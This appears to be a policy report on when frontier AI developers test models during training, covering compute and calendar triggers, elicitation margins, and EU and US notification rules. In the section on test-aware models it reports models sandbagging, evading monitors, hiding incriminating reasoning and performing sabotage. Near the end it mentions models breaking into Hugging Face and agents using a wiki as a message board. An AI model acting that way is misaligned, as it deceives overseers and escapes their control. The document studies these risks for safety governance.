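Under the fourfold rule, nearly all of the 27% falls after day 25, when the developer has no further test until training ends. The early tests do little good because the model is very unlikely to have the ability by then. Testing every 20 days takes five tests and makes a crossing much less likely to go unnoticed until the end.

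The result also depends on which earlier model is used as the baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) compared each model with the last one given a comprehensive assessment. If that earlier model used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the new run is only three times as large and never triggers the fourfold rule. If the new run's algorithms are also 1.5 times as efficient, its effective compute will reach four times the earlier model's on day 89. A small change in the efficiency estimate therefore determines whether the rule requires a test during the run.

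Reinforcement learning (RL) is a bigger problem for these rules. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses 10^24 on RL. The total grows by only 11%, far too little to trigger even a twofold rule, although the RL may account for much of what the model can do. A developer could adjust for this by estimating effective compute from performance. Version 2.2 partly did this by defining a "notably more capable" model by its results on automated tests and expressing the difference as a multiple of effective compute. With this approach, however, a developer has to run the automated tests before it knows whether the rule requires further testing.

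### Testing by date or by stage

A rule based on calendar time is simple, and it covers improvements made without further training, such as better instructions or tools, which a measure of training computation would miss. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive assessment once six months of such improvements had accumulated. According to the text METR quotes, the policy used calendar time because Anthropic had no more precise way to estimate the effect of these improvements.

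The weakness of testing at fixed intervals is that a training run can end before the first test is due. If the interval is counted from the start of the 100-day run, a three-month rule leads to one test during training, around day 91, and a six-month rule leads to none.

Testing at the end of each training stage gives the developer results when it is deciding whether to start a new kind of training or give staff access. The results are also easier to compare across models, because a model at the end of pretraining is in a similar state to its predecessor at the same stage. But pretraining can last for months, and a long RL stage can change the model greatly before it ends, so a developer that tests by stage needs to divide long stages into shorter ones.

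### Using a cheap test as a warning

Many developers now run a quick test often and a full test only when the quick one gives them reason to. According to the Frontier Model Forum, suitable signals for the quick test include benchmark scores and perplexity on scientific or technical text. Perplexity is a measure of prediction error derived from the loss. Staff look for results that break from the pattern of earlier models. Some developers have begun to build dashboards that show these signals during training, though this isn't yet established practice.

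A warning test has to be hard enough to show improvement over the previous model. If that model already scored 98% on a benchmark, the new one can't score much higher. But if the tasks are too hard, unfinished models score zero even as they improve. Developers can avoid this by giving partial credit for completed steps or by including tasks of varying difficulty.

The Forum accepts that nobody can yet reliably infer real-world ability from a rise in a benchmark score. A warning test that raises no alarm is therefore only weak evidence of safety. False alarms can also occur, for instance if the test questions were in the training data, but they matter less because an alarm only leads to a better test.

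Quick tests use few resources, so developers should run them every few days. They should also run full tests at the end of pretraining, during any long RL stage and before staff start using the model, whether or not the quick tests have given a warning. The full tests are needed because the quick ones can miss the ability that matters.

### The intervals companies have published

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, required tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute, even partway through a run, and every three months. A year later, Anthropic found in a compliance review that it had finished its most recent tests three days late. It said staff had used the time to improve elicitation, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The extension was a reasonable way to avoid rushing, but it left more time for a model to improve between tests.

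In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* set a stricter rule, under which the company would test models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, aimed to test at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

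All three companies have since moved away from fixed multiples. OpenAI's 2025 framework, as quoted by METR, applied mainly to deployments, including major internal ones. OpenAI would test a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggested that the model might pose a severe risk before release. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave the end of a pretraining or later training run as an example of when the company might run tests.

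| Developer | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold rise or three months (2023), later fourfold or six months | Report every three to six months, plus extra analysis of much riskier models (July 2026) |
| OpenAI | More than twofold rise or major breakthrough (2023) | Before covered deployments and at selected checkpoints (2025), with an alignment test before internal use (2026) |
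| Google DeepMind | Sixfold rise or three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | At various points, such as the end of a training run (2025) |

Other companies' rules on when to test vary. Naver, a South Korean internet company, planned to test every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Microsoft committed to warning tests during and after pretraining, before deployment, and at least every six months. Meta planned to test a first checkpoint, then test further if the model performed well enough. Amazon promised tests during training, but the passage METR quotes gives no interval. The EU's Code of Practice lets developers set their own trigger points for lighter tests.

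Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has already analysed publicly. The policy's main sections don't set a testing interval in compute. The duty to publish also depends on a model being in use, so it may not cover an unused checkpoint that is still training. Anthropic may well test such checkpoints, but its policy no longer states how often.

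OpenAI has moved towards setting safety measures by stage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, provides only that risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's lifecycle, including during development. By September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out its measures by stage, with isolated environments during research and alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use.

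Testing at these decision points is better than testing each time training compute grows by a set multiple, because RL adds little to that compute. But outsiders can't easily check a promise to test "at various moments", whereas they could check a fourfold rule against a company's compute records. Companies that drop their numerical rules should therefore publish the dates of their tests or a maximum gap between them.

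### What happens while the test is running

A test result describes the model as it was when the test began. Suppose the developer starts a ten-day test on day 25 of training and training continues. When the result arrives on day 35, the model has had 40% more computation than the version tested. With a two-week test, the difference would be 56%. For a ten-day test, the difference is smaller later in training, falling to 20% if the test starts on day 50 and about 12% if it starts on day 80.

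The safety buffer has to cover growth during a test as well as between tests. Anthropic's early policy combined its fourfold interval with a sixfold buffer, so a test was meant to flag a model while it was still a factor of six below the threshold. Suppose a checkpoint narrowly passes on day 6. The next test begins on day 25, after a fourfold rise in computation, and its result arrives on day 35. Computation has by then grown 5.6-fold since the last pass, which the buffer just covers. If the test took two weeks, the growth would be 6.2-fold, and the model could cross the threshold before anyone saw the result.

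This calculation assumes that the developer can tell when a model is a factor of six below a threshold. Anthropic admitted in its 2024 review that it could not tell this with confidence. Its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish this buffer, and it relied on observations and rough predictions instead. It judged the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly.

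Developers can avoid the delay by pausing the main run until the result arrives, but this leaves expensive chips idle unless there is other work for them. They can also start the test earlier. In the previous section's example, the run reached its fourfold buffer point on day 44, so a developer that wanted an answer by then would need to start a ten-day test on day 34. A third option is to put stronger safeguards in place before the test and keep training. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar approach for early deployments, in which developers adopt safeguards sufficient for the whole range of likely results and carry out detailed tests in parallel.

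Even a finished model can take weeks to assess. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed, 25 days after the company's first warning, that Astra had reached the Critical level.

### Why a checkpoint can look weaker than the finished model

One reason is the learning rate, which controls how far the training software moves the weights at each step. It is high for much of pretraining so that the model learns quickly. But large steps keep moving the weights past their best values, so the loss falls further when the software lowers the rate towards the end. A checkpoint from the middle of the run is saved before this further drop in loss.

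Hoffmann and colleagues, whose work on Chinchilla appears in the previous section, saw this effect when they compared training runs of different lengths. A checkpoint taken partway through a long run had a higher loss than a model trained on the same amount of data with a schedule designed to end there. They thought this was partly why Kaplan and colleagues misjudged how much data a model needs. A safety team that relies on unadjusted checkpoints could similarly overestimate how far a model is from a threshold.

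A checkpoint from pretraining hasn't learned to follow instructions. If a tester asks it a question, it may respond with more questions, because text like that often contains several in a row. The model can therefore fail a test even if it has the relevant knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum warns that developers may learn little from an early model's benchmark results before fine-tuning.

Later in development, once safety training has taught a model to refuse dangerous requests, a low score may mean only that the model declined to answer. Someone who steals the weights can remove that training, so testers need to know what the model could do without it.

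Weak elicitation can make tests at any stage understate what a model can do. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which testers ask the model to reason step by step, and best-of-N, in which they take the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. But a single attempt per task would clearly mislead anyone assessing the risk from an attacker who keeps trying, because a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

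Testing a model with a simple set-up can greatly underestimate its abilities. In Pimpale and colleagues' comparison, a better set-up nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on software tasks. A new checkpoint is likely to be tested with something closer to the simple set-up, because nobody has had time to build tools around it.

For these reasons, a positive result from a checkpoint is much stronger evidence than a negative one. If an unfinished model can carry out a dangerous task despite these handicaps, the finished model probably can too. If it fails, the model may lack the ability, or the test may have missed it. OpenAI's 2025 framework, quoted by METR, treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use.

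### Finishing a copy early

Developers can remove much of the learning-rate effect with a short side run. They copy the checkpoint, train the copy briefly while lowering its learning rate to near zero, and test the result. The main run can continue from the original checkpoint with its schedule unchanged.

Side runs take a modest amount of computation. If each uses a tenth of the computation that went into its checkpoint, one on day 25 uses as much as 2.5 days of the main run, and one on day 50 uses as much as five days. Doing both would add 7.5% to the computation for a 100-day run.

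The evidence for the method is good as far as loss is concerned. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele et al., 2024) found that a constant learning rate followed by a short cooldown performs about as well as the usual schedule, which requires developers to decide the length of training in advance. The models tested were far smaller than frontier ones. Meta used a version of the method while developing Llama 3. To judge the value of new data, it lowered the learning rate of a half-trained model with 8 billion parameters to zero over 40 billion tokens.

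The final phase of training has a less predictable effect on particular abilities. When Meta added mathematical problems to the final phase of pretraining, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's score on school mathematics improved by 24%, but the largest model's gain was negligible. Developers therefore can't assume that a large model will gain as much as a small one. They need to finish training a copy of the large model to measure the effect.

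### Adding fine-tuning before the test

The model from a side run may still be bad at following instructions. The developer can fix this by fine-tuning it to answer questions, use tools and stop refusing. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, as quoted by METR, required at least basic fine-tuning of this kind for comprehensive assessments. Staff were also to assume that attackers might steal the weights, and to consider the tools and expert prompts that a realistic attacker would have. OpenAI planned to test a version of the model that rarely refused for safety reasons, with the best available tools.

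Developers can go further and fine-tune the copy on the dangerous task itself. In 2023, OpenAI promised to do this by testing a "worst known case" version adapted to each kind of misuse. Such a version shows more directly what a thief could turn the checkpoint into. It can also give early warning of an ability that has not yet emerged, as in Snell and colleagues' work.

That work is the best evidence for the method, but it has limits. Its fourfold range would just cover the last gap in the 100-day run, from day 25 to day 100, but not a long RL stage afterwards. The work's results also came from ordinary benchmarks. Finally, a developer needs suitable examples for fine-tuning, which may not exist for a new kind of attack.

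METR compared twelve safety policies and found commitments on elicitation in seven and on the timing of tests in nine. The two commitments belong together because testing more often is of little use if the tests can't bring out what the model has learned.

### Leaving a margin on the score

Because of the remaining weaknesses, a score somewhat below the danger level should be treated as if it had reached that level. It is hard to decide how large this margin should be.

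Suppose experts decide that a model is dangerous if it can complete half of a set of 100 tasks, and a checkpoint completes 35. Chance gives this result a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the true rate could be 44%. If the testers used a poor set-up, better elicitation might add another 29 points, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To allow for both errors in full, the developer would have to raise the alarm at 12% instead of 50%.

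A threshold that low would produce many false alarms. Improving elicitation is usually more sensible, because each point it adds to the test score reduces the margin needed by one point.

A score of zero doesn't rule out rare successes. If a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters most in cybersecurity, where an attacker can often check automatically whether an attempt has worked.

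The evidence for margins is weaker than the evidence for side runs or fine-tuning, and Anthropic's difficulties with its sixfold buffer show how hard margins are to justify in practice. A developer can do better by keeping records from earlier models and comparing each checkpoint's score, after a side run and fine-tuning, with the finished model's score. The margin should cover most of the differences. If the last five models gained between 5 and 20 points, a 10-point margin is too small.

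### How developers have used early versions

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gives an early example of safety tests that did not cover the released model. Before release, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without help. It found early versions ineffective at this. But the testers could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version, which OpenAI said had improved in some of the areas that had limited the earlier ones.

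Developers have since tested a wider range of versions. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (the report on tests and safeguards released with the model) covers six snapshots, including an early one with little fine-tuning, versions without training to refuse, candidates for release and the final model. Different snapshots did best in different areas, and Anthropic based its decision on the highest results. This is a sound rule, because a later version can be less capable in some areas than an earlier one, and staff or thieves may have access to the earlier one.

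OpenAI has also tested versions of its models without safeguards. According to METR, OpenAI found that such versions of models like deep research, its system for long research tasks on the web, were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Testing only the finished product, which is trained to refuse harmful requests, would have given less warning.

More recently, OpenAI has begun to use an alignment evaluation that can block a model's internal use, according to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also encrypts checkpoints and monitors everything the model does inside the company. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, reviewers or automated systems flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A test before internal use protects staff and company systems, but it comes too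 late to prevent harm that a model causes during RL.

### Models that recognise tests

All these methods assume that the model performs as well as it can. Some models can tell when they are being tested, and some can deliberately underperform. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, and much stronger models have appeared since.

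A model that recognises a test won't necessarily cheat on it, but OpenAI reported in its overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model could underperform on purpose without its monitors noticing, and could sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage. Astra was also better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI based these findings largely on tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and its other tests found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. The results show that Astra can do these things, but give little reason to think it does them without being told to.

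A negative result is weaker evidence if the model can detect and manipulate the test. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that AI systems may increasingly be able to do this. For models that can automate much of AI research, it recommends that developers carefully consider whether the models have tampered with the evidence about their own safety.

Comparing test results across checkpoints can reveal some misleadingly low scores. If a model's loss keeps improving but its score on a dangerous task stalls or falls, the developer should find out why. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends looking more closely at unexpectedly low results, which may come from a faulty test or deliberate underperformance. The comparison won't reveal underperformance that has been consistent from the beginning, because the scores show no sudden change.

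Developers can also watch what the model does during training. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all RL training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated reviewers. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it monitors. Monitoring can catch a model that breaks into another system during training, but it can't measure an ability that the model never uses.

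## What does EU law require when a run is expected to pass its threshold?

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that expects a training run to pass 10^25 FLOP must tell the European Commission within two weeks of knowing this, even if training hasn't begun. No similar deadline applies when a test shows that an unfinished model has gained a dangerous ability. The Act therefore handles expected crossings of its compute threshold fairly well, but it is much weaker on unexpected test results during training.

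### How the Act classifies a model

Article 51 creates a class of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could cause large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security. A model enters the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

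The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met", according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. The second trigger means the rule also covers models still in training. Developers allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold, according to Recital 112, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure*. Early notice also gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, time to prepare. This is especially important for open models, because safeguards are harder to add once anyone can download the weights.

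### What the developer has to count

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate the total computation before starting the large pretraining run. If the estimate is below the threshold, they should keep monitoring their actual and expected computation during and after training. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

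As a general rule, developers count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and later training | Tests that do not improve the model |
| Generating private synthetic data | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Samples generated for training and then discarded | Training a parent model used for distillation |
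| Earlier training of weights built into the model | Training reward models, and failed experiments |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. The same reasoning should cover the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning (RL). Under the guidelines, the borderline model from the first section, which finished pretraining at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, therefore crossed the threshold during RL.

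Leaving out tests is sensible because developers then have no reason to test less to stay under the threshold. The distillation exclusion is more troubling. If a 30-billion-parameter model trains on 5 trillion tokens written by the 400-billion-parameter model from earlier examples, training it takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP and generating the text takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is less than half the threshold, even though the small model may acquire many abilities from the larger one, which was trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

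Developers can estimate computation from the model's design, using the formula in the first section, or from the hardware:

computation = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved

A run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP that lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds) needs about 13,900 chips if each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and achieves 30% of it.

The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported estimate. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a run that ends up using 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP, so the duty to keep monitoring matters for runs planned just below the threshold.

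### Two runs on the calendar

Suppose the developer of the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model commits the computing resources on 1 March and starts training on 1 April. The planned total is far above the threshold, so the developer knows on 1 March that the model will cross it. The notice is due within two weeks, by 15 March, which is 17 days before training begins and 44 days before the total passes 10^25 FLOP on 28 April. If the developer wrongly counted the two weeks from the crossing, it would notify by 12 May, when training had already used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

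A second developer plans a 100-day run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, also starting on 1 April. No notice is due at first. On day 60, with 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP used, management decides to extend the run to 1.2 × 10^25 at the same daily rate. The two weeks for giving notice start with that decision.

| | Run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Run extended to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Developer knows the model will cross | 1 March | 30 May |
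| Latest date for the notice | 15 March | 13 June |
| Total passes 10^25 FLOP | 28 April | 21 July |
| Training ends | 9 July | 12 August |

Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission "without delay", and within two weeks at most. The notice can be short. The Commission asks for the estimated computation to two significant figures and a description of how the developer estimated it. A developer that accepts the classification doesn't have to include a forecast of the model's capabilities.

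### When does a developer know?

The dates in the table depend on when a developer "knows" that its model will cross. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) addressed this question in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a series published by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. They proposed that developers first notify when they finalize their computing resources, typically three to four weeks before training. They also estimated that developers would usually be sure enough that a model would cross one to three weeks before the final pretraining run.

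Under the second estimate, the developer of a run starting on 1 April would know between 11 and 25 March that it will meet the threshold. The deadline would then fall between 25 March and 8 April, possibly after training had begun. The earlier deadline of 15 March fits the guidelines better, because they may require a notice once a developer can reasonably foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold, a lower standard than certainty. A developer that has committed 3.6 times the threshold in compute clearly meets that standard.

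The deadline for the extended run is less clear. Management may have reserved extra chips in March in case the model did well, and may have thought an extension more likely than not. On a strict reading, the two weeks would then have started months before the formal decision on day 60. Erben and colleagues asked for more clarity about what counts as reasonable certainty, and the guidelines give no percentage. A developer in this position should notify early, because a notice takes little effort and waiting for a formal decision would let the developer choose its own deadline.

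Erben and colleagues also warned that it is becoming harder to identify when a developer knows that a model will pass the threshold. Some developers may update a model continuously, so computation builds up without a clear start or end. Others may add large amounts of RL to an existing model, which takes less planning than a new pretraining run and so gives the regulator less warning.

Because an early notice contains little evidence about risk, they recommended a more detailed submission after training and another when the model is final. They also wanted developers to report both hardware-based and design-based compute estimates so that the AI Office could compare them. Outsiders who must guess some inputs can get results that differ by up to a factor of two. An error of that size wouldn't change the classification of the 3.6 × 10^25 run, but it could hide the fact that the smaller run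 had crossed the threshold.

The study also recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that regulators could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Its projections of how many models would pass 10^25 FLOP by various dates in 2025 and 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000. A higher threshold would save work, but then neither developer in the example would have to notify. The guidelines keep the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

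### Contesting the classification

A developer can argue in its notice that the model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk. The European Commission expects this argument to include whatever the developer knows about the model's achieved or anticipated capabilities, such as actual benchmark scores or scores forecast from smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises giving details of the model's size, data, training methods and expected use of tools.

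The developer has to show that the presumption is wrong, and before training starts it can offer only forecasts. The Commission will also consider how far the planned computation exceeds the threshold, so the developer of the 3.6 × 10^25 model would find this harder than one planning 1.2 × 10^25.

A developer can't use planned safeguards to argue that its model poses no systemic risk. In the Commission's view, a model that needs safeguards to be safe still poses that risk, and the safeguards are part of managing it. Filing an objection doesn't suspend the developer's duties. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, so one whose accepted forecast turned out too low might have to do so partway through training.

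The Commission can also designate a model itself, including after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. A developer that doesn't notify the Commission when its model passes the compute threshold risks a fine, and its duties still start when the model passes the threshold. If the Commission designates a model for equivalent capabilities or impact, the duties start when it informs the developer. After at least six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment, but it must give new reasons.

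### Duties while training continues

Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against cyberattack. The European Commission considers that these duties apply as soon as a model meets the condition for classification. The larger run meets it on 28 April, with 72 days of training left.

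The Commission considers a single model's life to begin at the start of the large pretraining run and to include all later training by the same developer. A company therefore can't restart the compute count by giving a new name to a version with more RL. But one notice under Article 52 also covers all the later stages, however much they add to the model's abilities.

The Act's requirements are less certain for a model that may never reach the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Zhang Ying, a legal commentator, argues in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) that this exclusion leaves open whether the safety duties cover unreleased models at all. Zhang gives the example of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during internal testing.

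The Commission's guidelines support a broader reading for models that a developer is training and intends to put on the EU market. Requiring notice before training would make little sense if the duties began only at release. The exclusion is a more serious problem for a model that a company builds only for its own research. Such a model could be highly capable and widely used inside the company, yet fall outside these rules.

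### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act gives little detail on how to test an unfinished model or when to stop training it. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is more specific. It calls for each signatory to write a safety framework and approve it within four weeks of notifying the Commission. For the larger run, that deadline would be 12 April, less than two weeks into training. The signatory then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

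The developer must specify and justify in its framework the trigger points at which it will run lighter tests. These can be dates, amounts of training computation, stages of development or changes in who has access to the model. If the results warrant it, the developer must assess the risks more broadly or carry out a full assessment. The Code requires a full assessment before the model goes on the market, regardless of those results.

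Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model above the highest capability-based risk tier any of their models has already reached, and explain their assumptions. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. If the dangerous ability in the earlier forecasting example marked the next tier, the developer could include the 27% chance of reaching it during training in its framework. But the Code requires forecasts across a developer's models, so developers don't necessarily have to make a new estimate for every run.

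Measure 4.2 is the most important provision for a model that crosses a threshold during training. A signatory may proceed with development only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or if the signatory can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, it must take steps to make them acceptable "prior to proceeding". These steps include adding safeguards and assessing the risks again.

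The natural meaning of Measure 4.2 is that a developer must pause training until the risk is acceptable, because further training is development, though the measure doesn't explicitly mention stopping a training run. It also covers foreseeable risks, so a developer that sees clear warning signs in an early checkpoint shouldn't wait for the model to cross the threshold.

Measure 4.2 has a weakness, however, because each company sets its own tiers and decides which risks are acceptable. The Code limits this freedom by requiring a safety margin that accounts for later gains in ability, weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. But the right size for the margin is hard to establish, so two companies could both follow the Code and reach different decisions about similar models.

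The AI Office may also learn late of a signatory's decision to proceed with development. The signatory must explain why it made that decision in its report on the model, but it normally submits the report by the time the model goes on the market, when training is usually over. It can sometimes submit the full version up to 15 business days later.

The deadlines for reporting incidents are much shorter. Signatories must report within two days of learning that a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights or a model copying itself outside the developer's systems. These deadlines can apply during training, but only after an incident has occurred.

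### Who signed, and what binds the others

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The Act still binds companies that didn't sign the Code. They must show by other means that they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. The European Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Signing doesn't prove compliance, but the Commission may reduce a fine for a company that has followed the Code.

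A developer that has not signed the Code has not agreed to a rule like Measure 4.2 about when training may continue. It must still assess and reduce systemic risks under Article 55. The Commission could argue that continuing a dangerous run breaches that duty, but the argument would be harder to make because the developer never promised to stop.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission expected notices within two weeks for large runs already planned or under way. But it could not investigate developers, order corrective measures or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can now demand information, test models, restrict or recall them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

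The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, did not change the notification rule. The European Commission marks no changes in its text of Article 52 as of 27 July 2026. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the changes as delays to the rules on high-risk AI systems and new bans on certain sexual content.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that requests went to more than 30 companies, mainly those that weren't already in informal contact with the office. Huxiu names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients,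 but Cornelißen notes that the Commission hasn't said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received a request.

The known cases have concerned harmful behaviour, and no dispute over a compute notice appears to have become public. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. A spokesman wouldn't say when the report had arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether it was on time. He warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

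The breach of Hugging Face shows how little the regulator may learn about a model in testing through the notification system. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post.

The AI Office also has few people to follow up on what it learns. According to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), the new enforcement team has 38 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

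### A surprise rise in ability starts no clock

Suppose the developer of the 3.6 × 10^25 model tests a checkpoint on 14 May, day 44, and finds an ability it hadn't expected until after training. The developer had already sent its compute notice two months earlier, and Article 52 does not require a second notice for the discovery. If the developer signed the Code, it must assess the risk and should pause training if the risk is unacceptable. But if no incident occurs and the company releases the model on 9 October, the AI Office might not receive the model report until then, 148 days after the test. Even the extra submission that Erben and colleagues proposed would come only when training ended in July.

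The European Commission says that, until it adopts further criteria, only its compute thresholds trigger the duty to notify under Article 52, although the article, read literally, seems to require notice whenever a model has high-impact capabilities, regardless of compute. The developer of a distilled model at 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore discover a dangerous ability without having to notify anyone under Article 52. The Commission could designate the model, but it would first have to find out about it some other way, and it might never do so.

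The Commission can add benchmarks to the classification rules. Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining results from several benchmarks into a general measure of capability. Such a measure could catch an efficient model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, but it might still miss a model with one dangerous skill and otherwise ordinary scores, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models rather than by the harm a model could do.

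A better trigger for a second notice would be a test result that puts an unfinished model in a higher risk tier. Signatories already define these tiers and test for them during development, so the Code would only need to add a deadline of a few days for reporting such a result to the AI Office.

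## What do US and other national rules require before a model is finished?

California's frontier AI law covers a developer from the day it starts a very large training run, and New York's will do the same from 1 January 2027. Neither law requires an incident report just because an unfinished model has gained a dangerous ability. The federal government drafted a rule requiring regular reports on planned training runs, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind it before the rule took effect.

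### The federal reporting rule

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, directing the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly useful models that could also pose a serious risk to security or public safety. The department relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defence.

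The department sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would have required developers to report every quarter any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions about training security, ownership of the weights and safety test results, and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. The department estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models or computing clusters.

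The amount of warning the government received would have depended on when the developer planned the run. If a developer had planned by mid-January to start a run on 1 April, the notice would have been due on 15 January, 76 days before training. If the developer had decided on the run only on 1 March, the notice would have been due on 15 April, two weeks after training began. In the second case, the EU's two-week rule would require a notice by 15 March.

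President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had not issued a final rule, so no developer had to file a quarterly notice. The Defense Production Act remained in place, so a later president could probably use it to order similar reports without a new statute.

### California's vetoed bill

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have regulated training directly. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill would have required developers to adopt safety and security protocols before they started training, and to be able to shut a model down. Developers would also have had to assess the model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audits.

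The analysis quotes a warning that measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be unnecessary, but that waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared if AI abilities suddenly improve. This is a much smaller problem for a rule that requires developers to be able to stop training than for one that requires them to stop, because being able to stop costs far less and is useful even if the forecast is wrong. A developer surprised by a test result on day 60 would already have a plan for stopping and a way to carry it out.

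### Who California's current law covers

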